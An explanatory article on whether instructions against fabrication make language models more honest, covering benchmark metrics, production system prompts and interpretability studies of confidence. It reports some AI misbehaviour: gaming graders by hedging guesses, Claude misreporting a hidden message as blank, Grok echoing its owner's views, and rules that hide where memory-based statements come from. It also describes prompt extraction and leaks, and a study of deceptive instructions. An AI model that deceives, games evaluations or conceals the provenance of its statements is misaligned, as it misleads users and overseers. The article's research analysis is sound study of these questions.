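# Do instructions against fabrication make language models more honest?

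## Errors, lies and admissions of ignorance, and how they are counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text piece by piece from patterns learned in training. Some of that text is false but reads as smoothly as the rest, such as a wrong date, a court case that never took place or an article nobody wrote. Companies that build products on these models, and many people who use them, try to prevent this by adding instructions such as "do not make anything up", "say so if you don't know" or "cite your sources". Adding an instruction is easy and leaves the model itself unchanged, which makes the method attractive but also gives reason to doubt it. The instruction may change what a model claims, or only how its answers sound.

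Developers usually put standing instructions in the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation to set the model's behaviour. The model processes this text and the user's question together as one input. If the developer deletes the text, its influence ends. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how an input becomes an output, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. In one method, fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on chosen examples. In another, reinforcement learning, they score the model's outputs, and higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

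An instruction not to fabricate gives a model no new facts. At most it changes which of its possible answers the model gives, and it is easy to find cases where it doesn't do even that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, adding "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." In three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The condition "if you know" had no visible effect, though one question asked three times proves little, and the request for a bare date left the model hardly any room to admit ignorance.

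### Four kinds of answer

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and gives the same answer however neutrally the question is worded. This is an ignorant error, because the answer is false but matches the model's belief.

A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact without support. For example, a lawyer asks for a precedent, and the model gives the name, court and year of a case that does not exist. An invented detail is still a fabrication if it happens to be correct, as a guessed birthday will be about once in 365 tries.

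A model's statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model holds true and is meant to be believed by readers. "Holding true" here means what a model answers consistently when nothing pushes it towards another answer, and it implies no view on whether models have beliefs as people do. For example, a model lies if it says that a drug failed its trial when asked neutrally, but states that the drug passed when asked to write the manufacturer's press release. A villain's false line in a short story is not a lie, because readers aren't meant to believe it.

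Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or doesn't exist. A model that replies "I don't know" to a question about a stranger's birthday abstains. If it would have answered correctly, the reply is an over-abstention.

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Honesty is agreement between what it asserts and what it holds true, and it includes admitting when it does not know. A badly informed model that admits its ignorance is inaccurate but honest, while the writer of the press release above may have every fact right and still be dishonest. Better training data can raise accuracy without changing honesty, which is why Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, object that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. An instruction not to lie would not help in the Sydney case, because the model already holds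 its answer to be true.

### One name for several failures

Most research on false output calls it "hallucination", but researchers disagree on what the word covers. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, all from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% used the word for confident errors, 40% for any factual error regardless of the confidence expressed, 21% for output that departs from a document given to the model, and 4% for answers that contradict themselves. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes confusion about time and ethical violations such as defamation.

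The answer "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987", where 1987 is wrong, is a hallucination under the broad definition but not under the strict one. An instruction that only led a model to hedge its wrong answers would therefore look like a success under the strict definition and a failure under the broad one. Kim and colleagues surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought the field should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so themselves.

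The review also sorts wrong answers in a way that bears on what an instruction could achieve. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wording, instructions and settings for the randomness of the output. If the model gave the right answer at least once, they called the original error a semantic illusion, since the model could evidently reach the fact. If the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once, they labelled the question "expressed uncertainty". They used the term confabulation for the remaining cases, in which the model was wrong every time and never expressed uncertainty.

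When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions that two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered wrongly were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% fell under expressed uncertainty. After the researchers added the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know", confabulations dropped to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

The figures show that the model could admit ignorance on most of the errors that no rewording could correct. They are not a before-and-after test of the instruction. A single admission among many attempts was enough to relabel a question, so the figures don't show how often the model would admit ignorance with the instruction in place. The labels also cover only questions that the model had first got wrong, so they leave out any right answers that the instruction might have lost.

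### One hundred questions

A made-up example shows what the different counts measure. A model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly. Its developer then adds an instruction to abstain when unsure, and the model abstains on 30 questions, of which it would have got 24 wrong and 6 right. That leaves 54 right answers and 16 wrong ones.

Accuracy has fallen from 60% to 54%, so the instruction lowers the model's score on an ordinary leaderboard. But among the 70 questions the model still attempts, 77% of the answers are correct, up from 60%. The guessing rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model does not answer correctly, has also fallen, from 100% (40 of 40) to 35% (16 of 46).

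Now suppose the instruction had made the model abstain on 30 questions chosen at random. On average, this would remove 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

| | No instruction | Abstains mostly where it would be wrong | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| Wrong | 40 | 16 | 28 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% | 42% |
| Correct among attempted | 60% | 77% | 60% |
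| Guessing rate | 100% | 35% | 48% |
| Right answers lost | 0 | 6 | 18 |

The share of attempted answers that are correct distinguishes better judgement from blanket caution. It rises only if the model can tell which of its answers are weak and withholds them; random abstention leaves it at 60%. The guessing rate falls by half even when the model abstains at random, so a company that reports only a lower guessing rate has not shown that its model is a better judge of its own knowledge.

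Published "hallucination rates" differ in these respects. The guessing rate defined here is the same as the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the firm Artificial Analysis. That test also has a class of partly correct answers, which count as neither right nor wrong. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, uses nearly the same fraction and detects refusals by searching for typical phrases. One of the rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator. Calculated that way, the rate in the example would fall from 40% to 23%, and random abstention would not change it. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) defines "accuracy" differently, counting a correct abstention as a correct response. If the 24 well-placed abstentions were counted this way, accuracy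 in the example would rise from 60% to 78% instead of falling to 54%.

*Do I Really Know?* (2026) proposes a score that combines accuracy on attempted questions with the share of questions the model knows that it still answers. Assuming the model knows the 60 questions it originally answered correctly, it still answers 90% of them with selective abstention and 70% with random abstention. The harmonic mean of the two measures rises from 0.75 to 0.83 with selective abstention and falls to 0.65 with random abstention.

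Real models differ as sharply as the columns of the table. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article with the same title as the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Although o4-mini was slightly more accurate overall, the newer model was correct on 46% of the questions it attempted, compared with 24% for o4-mini, so its abstentions were far from random. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison shows that a model can abstain selectively, but not whether an instruction can make it do so.

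The results of *AA-Omniscience* are more discouraging for such instructions. *AA-Omniscience* gave every model a system prompt telling it to be clear when it did not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The models evidently responded to this prompt very differently. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%.

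Accuracy and guessing have remained only loosely connected. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model at its release, 57%, but a guessing rate of 86%. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the guessing rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. In the current standings, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest guessing rate, 4%. A model can also guess rarely without knowing much, as the small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest guessing rate, 8%.

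Measured guessing rates also depend on what counts as an abstention. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues wrote for their grading model include a sample answer to a question about who devised a philosophical thought experiment. The answer admits ignorance, then suggests two names, one of them correct, and the grader is told to mark it "not attempted". Under this rule, a model could lower its measured guessing rate by putting "I don't know, but" in front of guesses it would have made anyway. The phrase is useful to readers if it appears mainly before wrong answers, but not if the model adds it to every answer.

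### What a fair test needs

Measuring an instruction's effect requires running the same model on the same questions with and without it. Comparing different models cannot replace this, because models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, so an abstention that is sensible for one can be needless for another. *Do I Really Know?* similarly notes that counting unnecessary abstentions is no longer a problem when methods for reducing hallucination are compared on the same model. *AA-Omniscience* was built to rank models and did not test them without the instruction, so its results cannot show whether GPT-5 would have guessed even more often without it.

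Each question also needs several samples, because models choose their words partly at random, as the three birthdays showed, and a single correct answer may be a lucky guess. Jackson and colleagues found that the overall score hardly varied over ten repetitions, but they averaged over 6,000 questions. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard deviation from one run to the next can reach about five points, nearly as much as the six-point loss in the example.

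Finally, a test has to count the right answers a model loses by abstaining. As Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, and some tests would reward it for that. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* includes a trial of 100 questions in which abstention is always the correct response, so a model that refused everything would get full marks. Penalizing wrong answers only partly solves the problem. The main score in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and a model that always abstained would have scored zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models in the original test. This score works in the 100-question example, where it rises from 20 to 38 with selective abstention and falls to 14 with random abstention. But for a model that starts with 40 right answers and 60 wrong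 ones, abstaining at random on 30 questions raises the score from −20 to −14. All but three of the 36 models had no more right answers than wrong ones, so random abstention would not have lowered their scores and would have raised most of them.

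## What production system prompts say about truth

Apple put one of the best-known instructions against fabrication into a feature that drafts email replies. In the summer of 2024, the Reddit user devanxd2000 found what appeared to be the prompts for several of Apple's AI features in a system folder of a test version of macOS 15.1. Simon Willison (2024) reproduced the mail prompt in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*. The model receives an email, a draft reply and some questions with their answers. Apple tells it to work the answers into the draft in at most 50 words and adds: "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

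These two sentences prohibit a result without saying what to write instead. If someone emails to ask for a delivery date that appears nowhere in the input, the model can leave the date out, promise to send it later or invent one. The prohibition rules out inventing a date but doesn't indicate that the other two replies are acceptable.

Apple paired the prohibition with a second prompt, reproduced in MacRumors' *Apple's Hidden AI Prompts Discovered in macOS Beta*. It has a model pick out the questions in an incoming email and suggest short answers for the recipient to choose from. Apple's stated reason is that this "will help reduce hallucination in drafting the response". If a colleague asks which day suits best and the recipient taps "Friday", the drafting model doesn't have to make up a day. So even if the finished emails contained few fabrications, it would be hard to tell how much the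 prohibition had helped.

Apple may also have trained the model for this prompt, using an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one task and attaches to a general model. Willison had assumed that such features ran on adapters. The prompts seemed to be evidence against this, but he later added a correction that a developer can train an adapter to work with one specific prompt, so Apple may have used both. In that case "Do not hallucinate" could have acted as a cue for behaviour the adapter had learned, and the same words might do much less in another model.

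### Claude's prompts since 2024

Anthropic publishes the core system prompts of its Claude chat apps, so readers can follow one company's wording over more than two years. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that the first three are dated 12 July 2024. The prompts apply only to Anthropic's own apps, so products that other companies build on Claude through the API start without them.

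According to a copy on a user forum, *What is the Claude system message Anthropic uses?*, an early version of Claude's system prompt included a rule for questions about very obscure subjects, the kind that turn up no more than once or twice on the internet. Claude was to answer and then warn the user that it might "hallucinate" in response to such questions. Whenever it mentioned a particular article, paper or book, it also had to say that it had no search or database and might invent citations, so the user should double-check them.

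Neither rule required Claude to withhold anything. A model could invent a biography of a minor medieval bishop, add the warning and still comply fully. The rule on citations also applied however well the model knew the work, so citing *On the Origin of Species* required the same warning as citing an invented paper.

The warning had disappeared by October 2025. Neither the Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompt nor the Claude Haiku 4.5 prompt in that month's version of Anthropic's *System Prompts* contains it. One likely reason is that Claude had new tools. The Sonnet 4.5 prompt tells Claude to search the web for current news without asking permission, so Claude could not truthfully say that it has no access to search.

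Both prompts do tell Claude to admit ignorance on subjects where Anthropic could foresee that it wouldn't know the answer. If someone asks Haiku 4.5 about an event after January 2025, the limit of its reliable knowledge, it should say that it can't tell whether the event happened. If someone asks how many messages they can send, Claude should say that it doesn't know and point to a support page. This second rule was already in the Claude 4 prompt of May 2025, which Willison quoted.

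Anthropic filled other foreseeable gaps by supplying the missing facts. Both prompts include the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election. In the Opus 5 prompt, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic says it suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls. It adds that Claude knows of this only from the notice and should confirm it if asked. An instruction to be truthful could not replace these facts, because a model with no information about an event may deny that it happened without being dishonest.

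By 2026 Anthropic was also giving Claude rules about its own abilities and work. Under the Opus 4.7 prompt of 16 April, also in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude may say it lacks access to something, such as the user's calendar, only after it has searched for a suitable tool and found none. Under the same prompt, if a user asks Claude to send a message or set a reminder, drafting the text does not count as completing the task. This second rule comes close to forbidding Claude to claim work it hasn't done, but it defines when a task is complete and doesn't mention false reports.

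Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows a broader rule in the prompt of 1 September. When Claude states a web address, figure, name or other fact that it cannot verify, it should say so. If it has no real basis for such a detail, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". Claude also must not address people by a name that it has inferred from an email address or username.

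Taken literally, the rule on flagging covers nearly everything. Without a search tool, Claude can verify almost none of the names and dates it recalls, so an account of the French Revolution that strictly followed the rule would need a flag in every sentence. In the same prompt, Anthropic also asks Claude to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. The prompt sets no threshold for flagging, so Claude has to decide which facts are doubtful enough.

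Anthropic also tells Fable 5.1 to avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly", on the grounds that Claude is honest by default and such words make it sound disingenuous. This instruction affects only how honest Claude sounds, so a model could follow it perfectly and still fabricate as often as before.

A line removed from a prompt may have become unnecessary. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the prompt with its predecessor and concludes that prompts have to change as models' quirks and product designs change. Anthropic has cut 80% of the prompt for Claude Code, its programming agent, because more instructions and examples no longer reliably improve results with its newest class of models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*.

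The prompt archive records only part of what Anthropic tells Claude about truth, because a company can also convey what it wants through training. In January 2026 Anthropic published the "constitution" that sets out the values it trains Claude to have. Willison points out in *31 posts tagged "ai-personality"* that the constitution is more than ten times as long as the published Opus 4.5 prompt.

### The leaked Fable prompts

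Claude's apps also send the model instructions that Anthropic leaves out of the archive. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports asking Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that the published prompt no longer mentions. The model described detailed rules for the tool and attributed them to separate blocks of text that vary with the features in use. By its account, the guidelines for web search and citations are also in such blocks, which would explain why the published Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't tell the model to cite sources.

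Much longer versions have leaked. Shortly after the release of Fable 5.1, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted a text of about 275,000 characters, roughly ten times the length of the official prompt, according to *Fable 5.1遭黑客破解，27万字提示词泄露* (2026) from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Pliny posted its prompt the same day. The leaked text ran to 953,659 characters and the published prompt to 31,881, according to Phoenix's *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026).

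The published text is about 3% as long as the leaked one, but that comparison overstates how many rules of conduct Anthropic left out. In the leak, about 330,000 characters define 128 tools, and another 428,000 are manuals for 44 skills, such as booking a table by phone. Rules on behaviour, memory and safety take up about 196,000 characters, which is still six times the length of the published prompt.

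Some of the leaked rules directly affect honesty. When Claude phones a restaurant and a person answers, it must first say that it is an AI assistant calling on a user's behalf, which the listener would want to know. But when it draws on stored memories of a user, it must not use phrases like "according to my memory", because people might feel watched. This makes it harder for users to see where a statement came from.

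The most unusual instruction, as reported by 凤凰网, tells Claude to doubt its own judgement and consult outside documentation when optimizing accelerator kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on specialized chips. The leaked text reportedly states that Anthropic deliberately weakened Claude's ability to do this work during training. The reported purpose is to keep other developers from using Claude to speed up the training of their own models.

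This fits Anthropic's earlier policy, announced in June 2026, of limiting Fable 5's help with developing frontier models, including designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that users would not see these safeguards, and that the methods include changes to the prompt and light fine-tuning.

The Phoenix article describes the kernel instruction as forcing Claude to play dumb. But if training did weaken the skill, lower confidence is accurate. In that case the instruction, unlike "do not hallucinate", gives the model useful information about its own reliability that it may not be able to learn any other way. If the skill were intact, the same instruction would make Claude understate its ability.

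### Prompts from other developers

xAI publishes prompts for its chatbot Grok on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, when someone asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, sometimes looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering. As Willison records in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, xAI added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and excluded the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. The line is about honesty more than accuracy. An opinion taken from the company's owner might be correct, but a model that presents it as its own misleads the reader about where it came from.

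xAI also changed its instructions for questions about Grok itself. When users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI therefore told Grok to rely on its own knowledge and avoid searching. Anthropic tells Claude Code to do the opposite. In October 2025 Willison intercepted the agent's prompt and found an instruction to fetch the official documentation whenever users ask what Claude Code can do. Both instructions are sensible, since the web was full of jokes about Grok, while Claude Code's documentation is more recent than the model's training data.

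OpenAI's instructions for Codex, its programming agent, forbid it to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures when it runs on GPT-5.5, unless they are clearly relevant. This prohibition is very different from Apple's because the model can recognize a mention of a goblin by the word itself. No such word marks a citation as invented, so to avoid inventing one the model needs some sign that the work doesn't exist.

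Since April 2026, users have been able to give Codex a goal, and it keeps working until it judges the goal reached or uses up its budget. OpenAI implements this mainly through prompts that the software inserts at the end of a turn. If the model wrongly judges the work complete, it stops early, and the user may take an unfinished program for a finished one.

The various instructions also differ in how easily a reader could check whether the model obeyed.

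| Kind of instruction | Example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | Apple's mail feature: do not hallucinate | Nothing in the reply itself; the reader has to verify the facts |
| Permission to admit ignorance | Fable 5.1: say "I don't know" when there is no real basis for an answer | An admission is visible, though it may be needless |
| Order to consult a source | Claude Code: fetch the documentation before answering | The agent's log shows whether it opened the page |
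| Order to warn the user | Early Claude: say that citations may be invented | The warning is visible, but accompanies real and invented works alike |
| Standard for finished work | Opus 4.7: a draft is not a sent message | The user can look for the message |

### Marc Andreessen's prompt

Users can give a chatbot their own standing instructions. In May 2026 the investor Marc Andreessen posted a custom prompt that begins by telling the model it is a world-class expert in all domains. The prompt also instructs the model to verify its work, double-check every fact and citation, "Never hallucinate or make anything up", and say so if it doesn't know something.

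Several instructions in Andreessen's prompt conflict. He forbids disclaimers but wants explicit confidence levels from "high" to "unknown". He tells the model that it is an expert in everything, but expects it to admit ignorance. He also asks for answers as long and detailed as possible, which leads the model to make more claims, each of which may be wrong.

Many people ridiculed the post. Tangermann collects some of the reactions in *Marc Andreessen Mocked for Accidentally Revealing…*, including the journalist Karl Bode's joke that one can "just demand that the LLM not make errors". MacRumors readers had made similar jokes about Apple's prompt in 2024. One of them stated the objection more precisely, saying that the AI does not know whether it is hallucinating.

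Alberto Burneko made the longest case against the prompt, in Defector's *You Should Never Be The Most Sycophantic Participant In A Conversation With A Chatbot*. Burneko argues that chatbots never made mistakes out of a belief that mistakes were acceptable, so forbidding mistakes doesn't address their cause. If a command could make a model infallible, Burneko argues, its developers would have built it in. At best the model produces text that appears to follow the instructions, which Burneko concedes today's chatbots can do to some extent.

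The argument succeeds against anyone who expects infallibility, but part of Andreessen's prompt sets a lower standard. "If you don't know something, just say so" is close to the rule that Anthropic wrote into the Fable 5.1 prompt four months later. A fallible model can follow it if most of its abstentions are on questions it would have answered wrongly. Even the small models that Kim and colleagues tested could admit ignorance on many of the questions they otherwise got wrong, once an instruction allowed it.

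Burneko also argues that the prompt can mislead the person who writes it. Having told the chatbot not to invent anything, Andreessen can assume that its answers are real and meet the prompt's standards, although nobody has checked them. This danger exists even if the instruction reduces errors somewhat, because the user's trust may grow faster than the model's reliability.

### How far to trust the evidence

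Some prompts become public without anyone extracting them from a model's output. Apple's came from files on a computer, and Willison intercepted the one for Claude Code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Anthropic accidentally released more than 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code in March 2026 and confirmed the mistake.

Other prompts come from asking a model to recite its instructions, and the model may make some of them up. Richard Weiss, who extracted the prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 on the day of its release, was used to seeing models since Claude 4 invent sections at the start, but this time an unfamiliar text about Claude's values appeared. He had the model generate it ten times, and the versions differed only by one missing parenthesis. The text was genuine, but it was not part of the system prompt. Willison reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the document had been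 used in training, and added that such extractions are mostly faithful but not always completely accurate. Text that a model recites consistently may therefore come from a real document other than its system prompt.

Models can also misreport what they have received. According to 凤凰网, Pliny hid the sentence "I like turtles" in a tag that Claude's web version attaches to each message. Claude twice replied that the message was blank. When Pliny asked it to guess the sender's favourite animal, it answered "turtle". This was a single exchange, but it suggests that Claude's account of the unpublished blocks in its prompt may also be unreliable.

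Official copies can also be incomplete or out of date. When xAI explained in July 2025 why Grok had posted antisemitic messages, it blamed lines that had never appeared in the prompts it published. Anthropic replaced the Haiku 4.5 prompt after three months, so an old copy may no longer describe the product. Models can also receive instructions that developers don't see. Willison found that GPT-5 could give the current date even when a developer's own prompt didn't mention it, which suggests that OpenAI adds a hidden prompt. A developer who compares a prompt with and without a certain line may therefore be testing that line on top of other instructions that nobody outside OpenAI has read.

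Even a complete and current prompt shows only what a developer wanted. Testing whether a line works means removing it and comparing the results, and companies seldom publish such tests. xAI did describe one when it explained Grok's behaviour. It removed parts of the prompt and traced the behaviour to three instructions, including one to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people, but the account that Willison reproduces contains no figures. The programmer Ian Bicking also doubted that the prompt was the whole cause, since a small change to the prompt does not push other models into racism. If Bicking is right, the effect of a line depends heavily on how the model was trained.

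Anthropic's guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* explains that developers can set how much effort the model puts into thinking before it answers. In the company's tests, an instruction to answer directly without deliberating did not stop the model from thinking when effort was set to medium or higher. Neither company's test involved an instruction about truth.

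## What must happen inside a model for the instruction to work

The main argument against telling a model not to hallucinate is that it produces true and invented statements by the same process, continuing the text in front of it. The instruction therefore doesn't seem to name anything the model could stop doing, and is itself part of the text being continued. 4gravitons' *Make No Mistakes*, a May 2026 blog post about Andreessen's prompt, compares the instruction to a preface. The model goes on to write the kind of story that begins with someone telling an AI to make no mistakes. In fiction, that AI may well resemble HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which claims that its series has never made a mistake.

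The blogger still expects the instruction to have some effect. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the instruction may lead them to check that reasoning and find some real errors. But a model that rechecks its work too often may also replace right answers with wrong ones, as the blogger's classmates did when practising for a Danish exam.

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, posting as yoavg (2024), argues in *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?* that the instruction could work under two conditions. The model must be able to do what the instruction asks, so something inside it must differ between recalling a fact and improvising one. It must also associate the words of the instruction with that internal difference. Goldberg thinks developers can easily create this association by fine-tuning a model on pairs of good and bad responses to "don't hallucinate",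 and guesses that they have already done so with strong commercial models.

Goldberg also mentions a simpler way for the instruction to work. A model can have a fact stored in its weights and still get it wrong, because it chooses words partly at random. Training could make it stick more closely to its most likely answer whenever the instruction is present. This would help only with facts the model has stored.

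One commenter replied that a system that only manipulates symbols can't find out which of many possible worlds is real, however its text is adjusted. That is a good reason to doubt that an instruction can correct a false belief. But a model can abstain without inspecting the world if it has some internal sign that it has failed to recall anything.

Suppose a user asks when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born. If Goldberg is right, the model first either recognizes the name or doesn't. It then forms a signal that reflects how well it knows the answer. The instruction raises the level this signal must reach for the model to answer rather than abstain. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but rarely all of them in one model.

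### Recognizing the subject

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied recognition in two small open models from Google, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate components, to look for components that were active only for known subjects or only for unknown ones.

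They found components that worked for all four kinds of subject. One responded to Michael Jordan and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine".

These components also influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" component in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects. It also declined a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" component had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent person it had previously declined to answer about. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

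Ferrando and colleagues also found that the model processes known and unknown names differently. When it recalls a fact, later parts of the network attend to the name and copy information from it to the place where the answer will appear. These parts attend less to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" component reduced their attention even to known ones. This supports Goldberg's assumption that recalling and improvising are different processes inside the model.

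The researchers found the components in the base model, before Google trained it to hold conversations. Fine-tuning seems to have linked an existing signal to a new behaviour, declining to answer. But the chat model declined without being told to, so the experiment doesn't show that an instruction such as "do not make anything up" can act on the same signal.

Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). By default, a circuit in the model leads it to reply that it has too little information. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates components that suppress this circuit, and Claude answers. The circuit stays active for an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" components for Batkin, Claude fairly consistently claimed that he plays chess. Anthropic cautions that its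 method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Knowing the answer

A model may recognize a name without knowing the fact in question, so it also needs a signal about the answer itself. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the internal activity of the chat model Gemma 2B just before it answered. The best component they found was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. In ordinary text, it responded to passages about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

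Researchers often measure such a signal by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The component in Gemma scored 0.73, so it was informative but often mistaken.

A model's answers about its own knowledge can be less reliable than its internal state. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song. Its answers leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones, although it had components that distinguished them from the known ones.

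In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared models' confidence with their later decisions to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and first had the models answer every one. Their main measure of confidence was the probability a model gave to its chosen option, after a correction fitted on other questions.

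This confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B. A classifier that used Gemma's internal activity did no better, at 0.59. GPT-4o therefore has a much more reliable signal for following the instruction than Gemma does.

### From the instruction to the threshold

Kumaran and colleagues describe the decision to abstain with a simple formula:

P(abstain) = σ((T − C) / τ)

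Here C is the model's confidence, T is the threshold for answering, and τ sets how gradually the model shifts from abstaining to answering. σ turns any number into a probability. When confidence equals the threshold, the model abstains half the time. An instruction to be careful should raise T and leave C unchanged, since it gives the model no new facts.

In the second round, the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining and advised the models to choose it if they saw no clearly correct answer. The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did, and its confidence threshold for answering was about 77%.

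The prompt made GPT-4o much more cautious, but the model still chose poorly which questions to abstain on. It got 63.7% of the questions right in the first round. In the second, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Abstaining on the same number of questions at random would have left about 27.6% right and 15.8% wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%, far less than one would expect if GPT-4o had made good use of its confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.90.

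In a further round, the models were prompted to answer only if they were more than T% confident and otherwise to abstain by choosing the fifth option, with T running from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more often as T rose. The confidence it had shown before it saw any threshold still predicted which questions it would skip. A statistical model that used both this confidence and the threshold explained more than twice as much of the variation in abstention as one that used the threshold alone. This suggests that the instruction mainly changed how confident GPT-4o had to be before it answered, and left its underlying confidence largely unchanged.

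But GPT-4o didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the threshold stated in the prompt. According to the fitted model, it abstained half the time when the stated threshold was roughly 1.80 times its confidence minus 97.6. At 80% confidence, it therefore abstained on half the questions even when the prompt required only 46% confidence. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered all of them.

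Gemma 3 27B, given the prompt written for GPT-4o, abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions when the threshold was 100%. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second round, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Goldberg's association between words and signal evidently depends on the model, and even on the prompt's wording when the meaning stays the same.

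To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed Gemma's internal activity directly. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without any intervention, 66.5% when pushed towards low confidence, and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. The result is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers derived the direction of the push from trials that differed in how strongly Gemma preferred its best answer to abstaining. They may therefore have been pushing partly on the choice to abstain itself.

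A general order to be honest seems to change a model's internal state even less than a stated threshold does. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) had models judge statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" true or false under a neutral prompt, a prompt telling the model that it was honest and must always be truthful, and a prompt telling it to deceive. In Llama 3.1 8B, the internal states under the neutral and truthful prompts were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. The deceptive prompt shifted the states far more.

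The answers followed the same pattern. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B was right 97.3% of the time with the neutral prompt, 97.1% with the truthful one and 10.3% with the deceptive one. On some tasks, the truthful prompt changed other models' accuracy more, but not always for the better. It raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 88.6% to 94.5% on one set of facts and lowered Gemma 2 2B's from 78.3% to 60.7% on statements joined by "and".

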